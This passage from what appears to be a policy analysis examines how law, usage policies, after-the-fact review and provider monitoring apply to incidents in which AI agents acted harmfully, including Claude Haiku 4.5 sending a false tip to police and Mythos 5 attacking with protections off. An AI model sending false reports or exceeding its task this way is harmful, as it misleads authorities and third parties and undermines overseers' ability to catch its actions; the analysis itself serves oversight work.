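The exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market. It excludes testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it may still cover a test that reaches the internet by accident. The exemption seems less likely to apply to a model already on sale, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was when it sent the false tip. A broad reading would oddly subject a company to stricter rules for an agent it sold with safeguards than for one it tested without them.

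Usage policies have a similar gap because they govern what customers do with a model, and the agents in these cases were working for the provider or a government tester. A customer whose agent sent false information to the police could lose their account, but it would serve no useful purpose for Anthropic to suspend its own account.

### Finding out afterwards

The false police tip shows how little a late discovery can achieve. The police had received the tip long before anyone at Anthropic could respond, so any protection they had came from their own handling of it. Anthropic could still usefully correct its tests and warn others, but neither step would have helped if a detective had acted on the tip in July.

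Checking an agent's actions afterwards works best when the person checking would suffer from a mistake and can reverse it. A dot's user who opens the Activity view may notice an unwanted booking in time to cancel it. Xcelcor suggests looking once a week, which is soon enough to catch a subscription with a 14-day refund period but too late for a message that has already offended a client.

The maintainer of the software project and the police saw only what the agent sent them, and had no obvious way to learn who was responsible for it. The traceable identifier that Shavit and colleagues proposed for agents might have let the police contact Anthropic the same day, though it would not have prevented the false tip.

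Providers can also search records themselves, as Anthropic did. Incidents are easier to recognise in a provider's own evaluations, because the provider knows what the agent was supposed to do. In a customer's account, the same action may be what the customer wanted. If an agent submits a tip to the police, for example, the provider cannot easily tell from monitoring whether the user witnessed a crime. The disclosures therefore do not show that agents behave better in customers' accounts. Incidents there may be rarer because customers' products have more safeguards, or they may just be harder to recognise.

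The incidents provide little evidence about how well those safeguards work. Mythos 5 attacked with some protections off, and neither case tested whether a dot's user would spot a harmful action in a confirmation prompt or whether the dot's separate check would block one. Wallet approval would not have helped in either case, because neither involved a purchase. Filling in a public form requires no payment and may look routine, but it can harm the person who receives the submission.
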